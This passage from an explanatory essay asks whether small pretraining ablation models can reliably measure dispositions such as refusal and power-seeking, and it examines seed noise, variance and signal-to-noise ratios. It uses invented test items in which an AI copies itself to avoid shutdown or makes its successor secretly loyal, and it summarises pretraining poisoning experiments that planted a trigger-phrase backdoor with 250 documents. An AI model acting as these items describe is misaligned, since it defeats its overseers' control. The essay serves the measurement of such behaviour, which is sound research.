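# Measuring dispositions in small pretraining ablation models: signal, seed noise and scale

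## Small ablation models and what a disposition score measures

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's development. A developer runs billions or trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) through the model, and training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives more probability to the token that comes next. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained as an assistant. Its behaviour depends heavily on the text it was trained on. Two corpora taken from the web can still differ in their sources, how strictly they were filtered, how many duplicates remain and the proportions in which the sources are mixed. A corpus with all of these choices fixed is called a data recipe.

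Developers compare data recipes by training a small model on each and testing the results. These are called ablation models because everything except one choice, usually the recipe, stays the same, so that a difference in scores points to that choice. They commonly have between 100 million and 1 billion parameters, and the tests almost always measure ability. It is an open question whether the same method can also show differences in disposition, meaning stable tendencies such as refusing requests, flattering the user or choosing to gain power. One argument that it can is that small models already rank recipes well on ability and should do so for tendencies too. One objection is that a single small model's scores may mostly reflect chance variation in its training. Another is that these tendencies may appear only in larger models.

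### Why developers compare recipes on small models

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, note that research groups often test their corpora with different architectures, computing budgets and training settings, so a better score for one corpus may not be due to the corpus at all. Their testbed, DCLM, fixes everything except the corpus at each model size. A participant picks a size, filters a pool of web text or mixes in other sources, trains with standard code and settings, and scores the model on a standard set of tasks.

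The smallest DCLM model has 412 million parameters and trains on 8.2 billion tokens, which takes 26 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU. The next size is labelled 1B-1x but has 1.4 billion parameters; it trains on 28.8 billion tokens and takes 240 H100 hours. Both token counts follow a rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research found to be near optimal for a fixed amount of compute. A model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens takes 3,700 H100 hours, about 140 times as many as the smallest model.

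Testing recipes on small models is useful only if small models rank them roughly as large ones do. Li and colleagues compared ten methods of curating data and found a correlation of 0.838 between scores at 412 million parameters and scores at 6.9 billion. The correlation rose to 0.956 when the smaller model had 1.4 billion. They also tested whether a fixed set of training settings might favour one corpus. They used three corpora and five combinations of learning rate and weight decay, two settings that govern how training adjusts the parameters. The order of the corpora on the main score never changed, but the best corpus's lead over the second shrank from 4.5 points under the default settings to 3.3 points with a learning rate a tenth as large.

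Hugging Face developed FineWeb, a web corpus of 15 trillion tokens, using the same kind of experiment with somewhat larger models. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues report training over 70 ablation models, which took an estimated 80,000 H100 hours. The paper's appendix, the *FineWeb Datasheet*, gives the models' size as 1.71 billion parameters, while Hugging Face's *Model Card for HuggingFaceFW/ablation-model-fineweb-edu* gives 1.82 billion for one of the released models. Both figures are above the usual range. Tests of filters used about 28 billion tokens. Some tests of deduplication used 350 billion, because a random sample of 28 billion tokens from a huge corpus contains too few repeated documents to measure the effect of removing them. For each version of the data, Penedo and colleagues trained two models and averaged their scores. The two models used different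 random samples of the data and different seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random starting weights and the order of its data.

The tasks in both projects measure what a model can do. DCLM's main score, CORE, averages 22 of them, including school science questions, reading comprehension, commonsense completion, trivia and small algorithmic puzzles. CORE rescales the accuracy on each task so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. Guessing on four-option questions gives 25% accuracy, so an accuracy of 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) still uses CORE, with all 91,037 of its examples. FineWeb's eight benchmarks test similar abilities. They include MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, where even the questions on moral scenarios have set correct answers. BBQ and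 Winogender, which test for social bias, are partial exceptions in DCLM's wider set of 53 tasks, but neither counts towards CORE.

Penedo and colleagues also picked their benchmarks to suit small models, looking for scores that varied little between training runs on different samples of the same data, rose steadily during training and were above chance. A developer could also look for low variation between runs in a disposition test, but not for scores above chance, because the questions have no right answer.

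### What a disposition is and how to score one

A disposition is a stable tendency to choose one kind of behaviour over another, as distinct from the ability to do a task. For example, a model that can write a convincing phishing email may still tend to refuse when a user asks for one.

A base model has no fixed character and will continue a forum argument as readily as an encyclopedia entry, so the idea of a disposition needs some care here. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, use the term "alignment prior" for how likely a base model is to behave in an aligned or a misaligned way once a prompt has given it a particular role. Their prompts cast the model as an AI assistant, so the test measures how the model predicts such an assistant would act.

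If a tendency disappears when the question is reworded, it has more to do with the question than with the model. A tendency can also disappear when the model is retrained on the same data with a different seed. In that case it may be real in the original model, but a developer can't learn anything about the data recipe from it.

The usual test question, or item, describes a situation and offers two actions. Tice and colleagues used Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 to generate 4,174 such items from blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters on AI safety. In one item, an AI system designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the system's own goals. The same format also works for refusal (comply or decline) and sycophancy (endorse a user's mistaken claim or correct it).

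The tester can read off the probability a base model gives to each action in such an item, so the model doesn't have to write anything. *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* (2026) describes a procedure for the multiple-choice tasks in CORE that averages the loss over all the tokens in each candidate answer and takes the candidate with the lowest average. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a low loss means a high probability. Averaging is necessary because probabilities multiply along a sentence, and long answers would otherwise tend to score worse than short ones just because of their length.

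In an invented test item, an AI system that manages a company's backups learns that an engineer will switch it off tonight. It can accept the shutdown or copy itself to another server first. Suppose a base model's average loss is 2.10 on the words for accepting shutdown and 2.25 on the words for copying itself. These losses correspond to typical per-token probabilities of 12.2% and 10.5%, so copying gets 46% of the combined probability. Accepting shutdown has the lower loss, so the item scores 0, on a scale where 1 means avoiding shutdown. If a slight rewording of the question changed the losses to 2.20 for accepting and 2.12 for copying, the share for copying would rise only to 52%, but the item's score would jump from 0 to 1.

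A model's test score is the share of items on which it favours the action in question. If it favours avoiding shutdown on 172 of 400 items, it scores 43%.

A small model's score can depend heavily on which probabilities the test compares. Many tests label the options and compare only the probabilities of the labels, such as A and B. Li and colleagues found that models at the 1B scale scored about 25% on MMLU under this method, which is chance, but scored above chance when the test compared the probabilities of whole answers. A disposition test that relies on letters could therefore miss a disposition in a small model that a comparison of whole answers would detect. Tice and colleagues scored their personality questions by letter, but they used larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters. They also included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in midtraining, a late stage of base-model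 training on selected documents, so that the models would know the format.

A score near 50% is hard to interpret because it may come from a model with evenly balanced tendencies or from one that cannot follow the scenario. It may also come from a model that always favours the option listed first, since averaging over both orders then gives exactly 50%. Tice and colleagues had a similar problem with their personality questions, where a model whose training data lacked most discussion of AI stayed closer to chance than the others. They attributed this to the model's poor understanding of how an AI system should behave. On a capability test, a failure to understand is easy to see because it gives a score of zero after rescaling.

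### Standard deviation and standard error

*ReScraper* (2026), which presents a method of cleaning web text, reports five training runs of a 400-million-parameter model on the same corpus, each with a different seed. The CORE scores averaged 0.154 with a standard deviation of 0.0039, which is roughly the typical distance of a run's score from that average. Five runs on a rival corpus averaged 0.142, about three standard deviations lower.

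The standard error of an estimate, such as an average, is its standard deviation across many repeats of the whole measurement, each with fresh draws. For an average of independent numbers, it equals their standard deviation divided by the square root of how many there are. The average of the five *ReScraper* runs therefore has a standard error of 0.0039/√5, or about 0.0017.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the items in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible items. If each item scores 0 or 1 and the n items are independent, the standard error of the share s that score 1 is √(s(1 − s)/n). A score of 43% on 400 items has a standard error of √(0.43 × 0.57/400), or about 2.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 38% to 48%.

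Miller recommends averaging a model's probabilities, where they are available, instead of its sampled answers. Counting the items on which a model favours an action amounts to rounding each probability to 0 or 1, which can add noise. If the probabilities on a true-or-false test are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance of the item scores is 1/12, and Miller shows that rounding raises it to 1/4. Rounding can also change the score itself. A model that gives the power-seeking action a probability of 52% on every item scores 52% when the probabilities are averaged and 100% when the items are counted.

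Whichever score a tester uses, Miller's standard error estimates only how much that score would vary if the same model faced other questions, not how much it would vary if someone trained the model again.

### An additive model of a score

A fuller account has to include training. Imagine several data recipes with several pretraining runs on each, where a run is one complete training of a model from initial weights to final checkpoint. Every resulting model answers the same items in the same set of wordings. The score of one run, on one item, in one wording, is the overall average plus four parts:

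- The recipe effect is the amount by which a recipe shifts every model that trains on it. This is what the developer wants to know.
- The run effect is the amount by which one run differs from other runs on the same recipe, across all items and wordings, because of its seed or of randomness in the hardware.
- The run-by-wording effect is the peculiar response of one run to one way of phrasing the questions.
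- The run-by-item effect is the peculiar response of one run to one item.

The list omits effects that all models share because they cancel when two recipes are compared. If a scenario makes every model look power-hungry, or a phrasing raises every score by five points, both recipes' scores rise equally and the difference between them doesn't change. This holds only if both recipes are tested on the same items with the same wording.

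Variances make the parts easy to combine. When effects are uncorrelated their variances add up, a principle that *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (2023) applies to machine-learning scores in general, and averaging over k independent draws divides a variance by k. With S runs on a recipe, the run effect averages over S draws. Each run responds in its own way to each of P wordings, which makes S × P draws, and to each of N items, which makes S × N. Hence:

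variance of a recipe's mean score = run variance / S + wording variance / (S × P) + item variance / (S × N)

The square root of the total is the standard error of the recipe's mean.

The number of items, N, divides only the item variance, so a longer test measures a run more precisely but doesn't remove the offset that comes from its seed. If the seed leaves a run two points too high, that run will score two points too high, on average, on any batch of questions. Averaging the offset away requires other runs of the same recipe, each with its own offset.

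An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 percentage points for the run effect, 3 for the run-by-wording effect and 40 for the run-by-item effect. The last is large because a single item scores either 0 or 100. The variances are then 4, 9 and 1,600.

| Runs (S) | Wordings (P) | Items (N) | Run part | Wording part | Item part | Standard error (points) |
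|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 400 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 8 | 400 | 4 | 1.1 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 8 | 4,000 | 4 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 8 | 400 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.5 |

With one run and eight wordings, increasing the number of items from 400 to 4,000 lowers the standard error from 3.0 to 2.4 points, and adding more items would not lower it below about 2.3. Four runs with 400 items lower it to 1.5. At DCLM's smallest size, the three additional runs would take about 78 H100 hours. The standard error of the difference between two recipes tested in the same way is about 1.4 times the value in the table, because the variances of the two means add.

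Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, builds an additive model of the same kind for tests of finished models. It has terms for items, prompt wordings, the models used as judges and several interactions, and it divides each variance by the number of levels a design averages over. In his safety and ideology applications, the naive standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare pairs of model answers, naive 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of votes grew. Messing includes no term for the pretraining run and treats the model under test as fixed, which is sensible when the question concerns one released system. But an ablation model stands in for all the models its recipe might have produced, so an analysis has to treat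 its pretraining run as a random draw.

The possible size of the run-by-wording effect is a separate concern. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) reports a related ratio for stated preferences, based on how much a model's ranking of outcomes changes with the way of asking. When the ratio is near one, the result describes the model combined with one way of asking, and another way could produce a different ranking. A disposition score from a single wording may have the same problem.

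The formula also assumes that runs on the same recipe respond to a given wording independently of one another, which may not hold. If a corpus heavy in exam papers makes every model trained on it respond oddly to questions in quiz form, only adding more wordings will average out that effect, however many runs there are. The same applies to items, so a test still needs a wide range of wordings and items even when training is repeated many times.

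Tice and colleagues put every item to their models in eight formats, four phrasings in each of two answer orders, and took their error bars from the spread across the eight, so the bars reflect variation in question format. They trained one model per recipe, at about 20,000 H100 hours each. They give this compute requirement as the reason for not repeating runs with other seeds, and add that other research has found training surprisingly stable across seeds. Because S is 1, the full run variance enters any comparison between two models. The comparison can't be used to estimate that variance, because the difference in scores combines the recipe effect with the run effects.

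## The case that small models are good enough

Tice and colleagues had enough compute for only one training run per recipe at 6.9 billion parameters. A group working with models a tenth of that size can train dozens, on many recipes and with several seeds, and check whether the small models' results predict those of larger ones. The main argument for small models rests on experiments of this kind. On tests of ability, small models rank recipes in roughly the same order as larger models do, and developers can estimate and reduce the noise with little extra compute. A disposition test can use the same models and compare the probabilities of answers in the same way, so we might expect it to work too. In some other experiments, which bear more directly on dispositions, researchers deliberately changed the pretraining data and found that small models then behaved differently.

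### How often small models order recipes correctly

For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models, covering 25 data recipes at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds for each combination. The recipes draw on web corpora such as C4, Dolma and FineWeb-Edu, and many are close variants of one another, such as Dolma with and without its code. Full runs used 100 tokens per parameter, five times the near-optimal ratio of about 20. Only the 1-billion-parameter models have three full runs, because the second and third runs at smaller sizes stopped at 25% of the target compute budget.

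The main result is decision accuracy, the share of recipe pairs that a small model ranks in the same order as the large ones. The correct order comes from the average score of the three 1-billion-parameter runs on each recipe. With 25 recipes there are 300 pairs, and guessing would get half of them right. Models with 150 million parameters got about 80% right, or 240 pairs. Because the number of training tokens rises in proportion to the number of parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, and a 150-million-parameter run uses about 2% as much compute as a 1-billion-parameter run.

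Some of the 60 or so pairs that the small models got wrong must be near ties. Magnusson and colleagues found that the standard deviation between 1-billion-parameter runs on the same recipe could reach 2 percentage points on most tasks. At that level, the average of three runs has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If two recipes are less than a point apart on a task, the order taken as correct is itself uncertain, and even a perfect prediction method would sometimes disagree with it. A mistake about a near tie also matters little to a developer, since either corpus would do.

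The 80% figure is for an average of ten multiple-choice tests, and the individual tests differ greatly. ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, was consistently predictable with five orders of magnitude less compute than the target models used. For HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a description, small models were of little use until they reached a certain amount of compute, after which their predictions improved steadily. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, predictions were better than trivial only when they came from partly trained models of the target size. A developer therefore can't assume that a new test, including a disposition test, will work at 150 million parameters just because others do.

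A more elaborate approach is to train small models of several sizes on each recipe, fit a curve to their scores and extrapolate it to the target size. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this, and none gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the recipes at one small size.

The same pattern holds for a separate set of corpora. *open-sci-ref-0.01* (2025) compares eight of them at 0.13, 0.4, 1.3 and 1.7 billion parameters, with 300 billion tokens of training at each size. On the average of 11 tests, the order of the best corpora was stable across sizes, and the gaps between them widened as the models grew. The stable order is also some evidence that chance is not the main cause of the ranking, because each size required a separate training run. If two corpora differed only by luck, the same one would score higher at all four sizes one time in eight.

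A consistent ranking can still have an unexpected cause. The best corpus in *open-sci-ref-0.01* was Nemotron-CC-HQ, which contains generated text resembling instructions and answers. The 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens of it scored 50% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, while the model trained on DCLM's corpus scored 24%. On CommonsenseQA, where chance is 20%, the scores were 62% and 19%. These two tests account for about three quarters of the difference between the two models' averages. The generated text probably raised the MMLU score by making the model better at handling multiple-choice questions. The same could happen in a disposition test. If only one of two corpora teaches the question format, the model trained on it may show a clear preference on power-seeking questions while the other model scores near 50%, even if both corpora portray power-seeking in the same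 way.

### Signal, noise and their ratio

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which led the work on DataDecide, uses small runs to choose datasets and architectures and then scales up the best options, according to a blog post from August 2025, Ai2's *Signal and Noise*. The paper behind the post asks which tests are suitable for this purpose. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, propose that a useful test must spread different models apart by more than a single model's score moves about at random. They define three quantities:

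signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score of all the models

noise = standard deviation of one model's scores at its last n checkpoints / mean of those scores

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. The paper's measure of signal, "relative dispersion", is calculated from the final checkpoints of models trained with a similar amount of compute. For the DataDecide models, noise is the relative standard deviation over the last five checkpoints, averaged over all 25 recipes.

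MMLU and CommonsenseQA show why both signal and noise matter. In one comparison their signals were almost the same, at 0.054 and 0.056, but the noise was 0.004 for MMLU and 0.01 for CommonsenseQA. The signal-to-noise ratios were therefore about 13.5 and 5.6, and MMLU gave more consistent decisions when Heineman and colleagues repeated the comparison with different checkpoints from the end of training.

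Across the tests, decision accuracy correlated with the ratio of signal to noise, at 0.791, but not with either alone. The ratio therefore accounts for 62.6% of the variation in decision accuracy. An appendix that compares about 20 measures of spread gives a lower share for the same definition of signal, 56.9%, or a correlation of about 0.75. Either way, the relationship is strong but leaves much unexplained, as the selected results in the table show. The table's ratios are for 1-billion-parameter models, and its decision accuracies are for 150-million-parameter models predicting the order at 1 billion.

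| Test | Signal-to-noise ratio | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | 21.0 | 93% |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 11.8 | 74% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 9.8 | 89% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 5.5 | 55% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 4.2 | 73% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 68% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 46% |

All 30 benchmarks in the paper test knowledge, mathematics or programming, and none tests a disposition. But the framework doesn't require a right answer, and its ratio of signal to noise stays about the same whichever action the tester counts. This suits disposition tests, where that choice is arbitrary. If a model avoids shutdown on 5% of items and accepts it on 95%, a gap of two points between recipes is 40% of the first number but only about 2% of the second. Counting the other action changes both signal and noise,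 but by roughly the same factor.

The definition of signal is a bigger problem. Signal is the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring models, so adding another model can widen it but never narrow it. Suppose that all the recipes are identical and that scores follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation between runs as between checkpoints. Two models will then differ by 1.1 standard deviations on average. The expected gap is 3.1 standard deviations with ten models and 3.9 with 25. A ratio of about 4 could therefore come from 25 recipes that have no effect, while the same ratio from two recipes would be fairly good evidence of a difference.

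This calculation is only a rough guide. PIQA's ratio of 4.2 is close to what chance would give, yet small models ordered 73% of its pairs correctly. Checkpoints from one run also aren't equivalent to independent runs. Still, a ratio from a refusal test on three corpora isn't comparable with those in the table, which all come from 25, because the maximum gap tends to grow with the number of recipes. Using the standard deviation across recipes instead removes most of this dependence. In Heineman and colleagues' appendix, this version explained almost as much of the variation in decision accuracy as the one using the maximum gap (0.566 against 0.569).

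The ratio also changes with model size, rising on some tests and falling on others. On a set of 500 hard mathematics problems, it rose from 0.91 at about 1.5 billion parameters to 4.45 at 7 billion, because the smaller models could solve few of the problems. On SocialIQA, it fell from 8.7 at 1.5 billion to 2.0 at 32 billion. A low ratio in a small model may therefore mean that the test is too hard for it, and a disposition test with long or complicated scenarios could fail for that reason.

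### What checkpoints reveal about seeds

Measuring noise from checkpoints takes almost no extra compute, since the developer has to train the model anyway. But the noise that matters when comparing recipes is the spread between separate runs. To test whether checkpoint noise can be used in place of that spread, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 more models with 1 billion parameters, all on the same corpus. Ten differed only in their random starting weights and ten only in the order of the data. Training them took 23,000 GPU hours, or about 1,150 per model.

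They then compared the sources of noise across tests and found that checkpoint noise explained 82% of the variation in noise from starting weights and 86% of the variation in noise from data order. So if a test's score varies a lot between the last checkpoints of one run, it usually also varies a lot between runs. This is useful for choosing tests, but the correlation doesn't show that the two kinds of noise are equally large. If run-to-run noise were three times the checkpoint noise on every test, the correlation would be perfect, but error bars based on checkpoints would be a third as wide as they should be.

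The correlation also may not hold for dispositions, because it comes from capability benchmarks, where the final checkpoints of two runs have usually learned much the same facts. One run might settle early into one way of answering requests, while another run on the same data settles into a different way. Both would look steady from checkpoint to checkpoint, but the spread between them would be large. Only repeated runs can show whether this happens with tendencies such as refusal.

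Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, give another estimate of noise that seems reassuring at first. Their method puts each document's web address in front of its text for the first 90% of training and leaves it out for the rest. They trained each model only once because of the cost, so they ran a small experiment to show that chance would not have changed the results much. They took an ordinary model with 1.6 billion parameters that had completed 90% of its 160 billion training tokens, and finished its training three times, each time on a separate set of data. The average scores on ten tests were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1 point.

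The weakness of this experiment is that the three runs shared the first 90% of training. They started from the same weights, trained on the same 144 billion tokens in the same order, and separated only when the learning rate was already low, so each further step changed the model less. The result resembles the noise between late checkpoints more than the noise between seeds.

Averaging also hides much of the variation. The standard deviation on single tests was typically about 0.5 points and reached 0.9 on CommonsenseQA. If ten tests vary independently, each with a standard deviation of about 0.5, the standard deviation of their average is about 0.16. A disposition score usually comes from one test, so the figures for single tests are the better guide to how much it will vary.

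Gao and colleagues' method led ordinary training by 1.0 point on the average, ten times the standard deviation they measured, but complete runs could vary more. If each test varied between runs by 2 points, the upper end of what Magnusson and colleagues found at 1 billion parameters, the average of ten independent tests would vary by about 0.6 points and the difference between two models by about 0.9, hardly less than the lead. This is a pessimistic case. Gao and colleagues' variance test can't rule out luck by itself, but they also found gains at several model sizes and on three corpora, which makes luck less likely.

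DataDecide's models offer a more direct way to measure noise in dispositions, because Magnusson and colleagues have released them and encourage others to run new tests on them. A tester could put the same disposition items to all 75 fully trained models at 1 billion parameters, three for each of the 25 recipes, without training anything. The differences within each set of three would give the run-to-run standard deviation with a standard error of about 10%, provided that the deviation is similar across recipes. Comparing this with the spread between recipes would show whether the recipe effect exceeds the run effect. Testing the smaller models would then show how far down in size the same order holds.

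### Three ways to improve the ratio

Heineman and colleagues also tested three ways to improve the signal-to-noise ratio. All three helped on capability tests, but some carry over to dispositions better than others.

The simplest improvement is to drop the parts of a test that contribute mostly noise. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios, instead of all 57, raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. For AutoBencher, a set of machine-generated questions, using only six topics raised it by 5 points. Part of the explanation is that noisy subjects tend to contain faulty questions. An earlier review had found errors in at least 5% of the questions in each of 20 MMLU subjects, and ten of those subjects were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Ai2 concludes that the quality of a test matters more than its size. In its paper, 300 questions from ARC Easy gave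 less noise than all 30,000 from AutoBencher.

A developer could filter a disposition test in the same way, but this has two risks. First, some items will have a high ratio by luck, because the models used to select them happened to differ on them, so the developer should select items with one set of recipes and compare a different set. Second, filtering changes what the test measures. If scenarios about money separate recipes well and scenarios about shutdown do not, the filtered test will be about money, and still calling it a test of power-seeking will mislead readers.

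Another remedy is to average a model's score over its last few checkpoints instead of using only the final one. When 60-million-parameter models were used to predict the ranking of 1-billion-parameter models, averaging at both sizes raised decision accuracy on the average of all 30 tests from 68.9% to 71.3%. Averaging takes little compute and works for any kind of score. Heineman and colleagues note that it reduces only one of several sources of noise. The offset from a run's seed remains, because all the checkpoints come from that run.

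The last remedy had the largest effect. It replaces the share of correct answers with a continuous measure, bits per byte, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. This measure improves as the model gives the correct answer a higher probability, even if the model still chooses a wrong one. Decision accuracy from 150 million to 1 billion parameters improved on 90% of the benchmarks, rising from 46% to 77% on GSM8K and from 68% to 95% on MBPP. Magnusson and colleagues had already found that continuous measures made five benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the target models' compute.

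A disposition test has no correct answer whose probability could be used this way. The tester could measure bits per byte on the text of the power-seeking action, but a model that is better at predicting English would give both actions a higher probability, so its score would rise even if its tendencies stayed the same. To remove this effect, the tester has to compare the two actions, for example by measuring the share of their combined probability that goes to one of them. This measure is still continuous, so it avoids the rounding that Miller warns about. But *DataDecide* includes a measure of this type, the correct answer's share of the total probability of all the options, and on five of its ten tests the raw probability of the correct answer predicted better at small sizes. Much of the gain from continuous measures on capability tests may therefore come from general skill at predicting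 text, which a disposition test has to exclude.

### Behaviour that pretraining has changed in small models

Evidence about ability can support the case for small models only by analogy. Experiments that plant a behaviour through the pretraining data are more direct evidence, because they test whether a small model can acquire a tendency from its corpus at all.

An early example is *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, by Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), which used models of roughly 100 million parameters. In the most successful method, an automatic scorer rated passages of the training text, and a marker in front of each passage showed whether the rating was good or bad. When prompted with the "good" marker after training, the model produced undesirable text, such as insults, up to ten times less often than a model with ordinary pretraining. Models at the bottom of the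 usual size range for ablations can thus learn to separate two kinds of behaviour. However, the experiment didn't compare one natural corpus with another, and the markers explicitly labelled something that ordinary web text signals only indirectly.

Gao and colleagues obtained a weaker version of the same effect without rating any training text. They sampled 4,096 passages from each model and scored them with a classifier for toxic language. When the prompt began with Wikipedia's web address, the model trained with addresses produced text with toxicity scores several times lower than those of an ordinarily trained model with an ordinary prompt. The address also lowered the scores of a model trained without addresses, though by less. So the prompt alone produced part of what looks like a trained disposition, which fits the view that a base model takes on the character its context suggests.

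Poisoning experiments give the clearest result. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using three seeds for each configuration. They poisoned the corpus with documents in which a trigger phrase was immediately followed by meaningless text. With 250 of these documents, models of every size produced gibberish when the trigger appeared in a prompt, but with 100 the attack was unreliable. About the same number was enough at every size, even though the larger models trained on far more clean text and the poisoned documents were therefore a much smaller share of their data.

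This is the strongest direct evidence for using small models, because an experiment at 600 million parameters would have given the right answer about 13 billion. It also shows how large an effect can be when nothing opposes it. The trigger phrase appeared nowhere else in the corpus, so the model had only one thing to learn about it. By contrast, every large web corpus contains many examples both for and against tendencies such as flattery or refusal, and exchanging one corpus for another changes the balance by an unknown and possibly small amount. A method that detects the trigger phrase's effect with three seeds could easily miss a change in these tendencies, even with thirty.

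Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, come closest to comparing recipes on a disposition. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, mostly educational web text, mathematics and code. The safety interventions were harmful documents rewritten to explain the danger, harmful requests paired with refusals and, in some versions, a tag marking unsafe content. One model received this material from the start. Others received it after training on only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of the tokens, and another trained only on safe text throughout.

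The researchers then gave the base models the beginnings of harmful texts and measured how often they continued them in an unsafe way. The model trained only on safe text did worst. Under ordinary sampling, the models whose interventions began after 20% or 60% of training did best. The differences were clearest after further training on school mathematics problems, which is unrelated to safety but can weaken a model's refusals. After this training, the model whose interventions began at 20% was the safest under ordinary sampling. With a different sampling method, which discards continuations likely to lead to the unsafe-content tag, the model that had seen the tags from the beginning did best.

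The graphs of these results have error bands over five seeds, but the appendix describes five samples of each model's responses and mentions no repeated pretraining. The bands therefore show how much a given model's answers vary, not how much models trained in the same way would differ from each other. Each pretraining run occupied 32 H100 GPUs for six to seven days, or roughly 5,000 GPU hours, so repeating runs takes a lot of compute even at this size. Sam and colleagues also did not hold the total amount of safety material constant, so models with earlier interventions received more of it as well as receiving it sooner.

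The broadest finding, that a model trained with some safety material is safer than one trained with none, is supported by several models and by tests at different stages of training. The finer result, that introducing the material 20% or 60% of the way through training is better than introducing it at the start, is based on differences between single runs. Refusal can vary between runs of the same recipe, so a lucky seed at 20% and an unlucky one at the start could produce the same pattern.

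## The case that one run mostly measures itself

The doubt about Sam and colleagues' result applies to any comparison of single runs, and it is more serious the more refusal varies between runs of the same recipe. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured this variation directly. They used the base models from DataDecide, which has three full runs of each of 25 recipes at 1 billion parameters. They gave every model the same assistant training and counted how often each failed to refuse harmful requests. The recipe accounted for about half of the variation in that rate, and chance in pretraining and assistant training accounted for the rest.

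### How far refusal rates differ between runs

The assistant training had two stages. In the first, each model trained on about 866,000 examples of requests and responses, some of which taught it to decline harmful requests. In the second, it trained on about 378,000 pairs of responses, learning to prefer the better one in each pair. Chang and colleagues put each of the 75 base models through both stages twice, using seeds that changed only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

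Each model then gave 20 responses to each of 3,212 adversarial prompts containing harmful requests. WildGuard, an automatic classifier, labeled each response as a refusal or not. A model's non-refusal rate is the share of its coherent responses that were not refusals, averaged over the prompts. Chang and colleagues corrected for WildGuard's errors, then divided the variation in this rate among three sources.

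| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Seed for assistant training | 19% | 11% to 37% |

The intervals are wide because there are only 25 recipes with three runs each. The recipe's share could be anywhere from an eighth to two thirds. The share also depends on which recipes are compared. It would be larger in a more varied set than DataDecide's, even if the noise stayed the same.

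Before the correction, the recipes' average non-refusal rates had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. An estimate of a recipe's average from a single model had a standard error of 3.44 points. The signal-to-noise ratio, measured as a ratio of standard deviations, was therefore about 1.

The standard error of 3.44 combines variation from the pretraining run and the assistant-training seed. The uncorrected variance shares of 51%, 31% and 18% imply standard deviations of about 2.7 points for the run and 2.1 points for the seed. Their squares add up to the square of 3.44, apart from rounding. The run effect is somewhat larger than the 2 points in the invented example used with the additive model of a score.

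The difference between two single models has a standard error of 3.44 × √2, or about 4.9 points. A gap between two recipes would have to exceed about 9.5 points to fall outside the range that chance produces 95% of the time. If the recipes' averages follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3.5, two random recipes differ by only about 4 points on average.

Chang and colleagues also counted how often a comparison of single models gives the wrong order. For each pair of recipes, they took one model from each and checked whether the two came out in the same order as the averages of all six models per recipe. The order was reversed in 23.4% of comparisons. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. If the recipe averages and the errors both follow normal distributions, the expected share of reversals is:

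share reversed = arccos(ρ) / π, where ρ = 3.5 / √(3.5² + 3.44²) ≈ 0.71

This gives about 25%. The observed share is slightly lower, which makes sense because each six-model average includes the model under test and so agrees with it a little too often.

By the same measure, small models were better for ranking recipes on ability. Scores from models with 150 million parameters, averaged over Magnusson and colleagues' ten capability tests, put about 80% of recipe pairs in the correct order. Refusal scores from single models with 1 billion parameters, which take roughly 50 times as much compute, did so for 76.6%. The comparison is loose because an average of ten tests is steadier than one score, but it suggests that success in ranking recipes on ability is a poor guide to how well one run will rank them on refusal. Using three base models per recipe, each with one assistant-training seed, lowered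 the standard error from 3.44 points to 1.99.

### Why a longer test would not help

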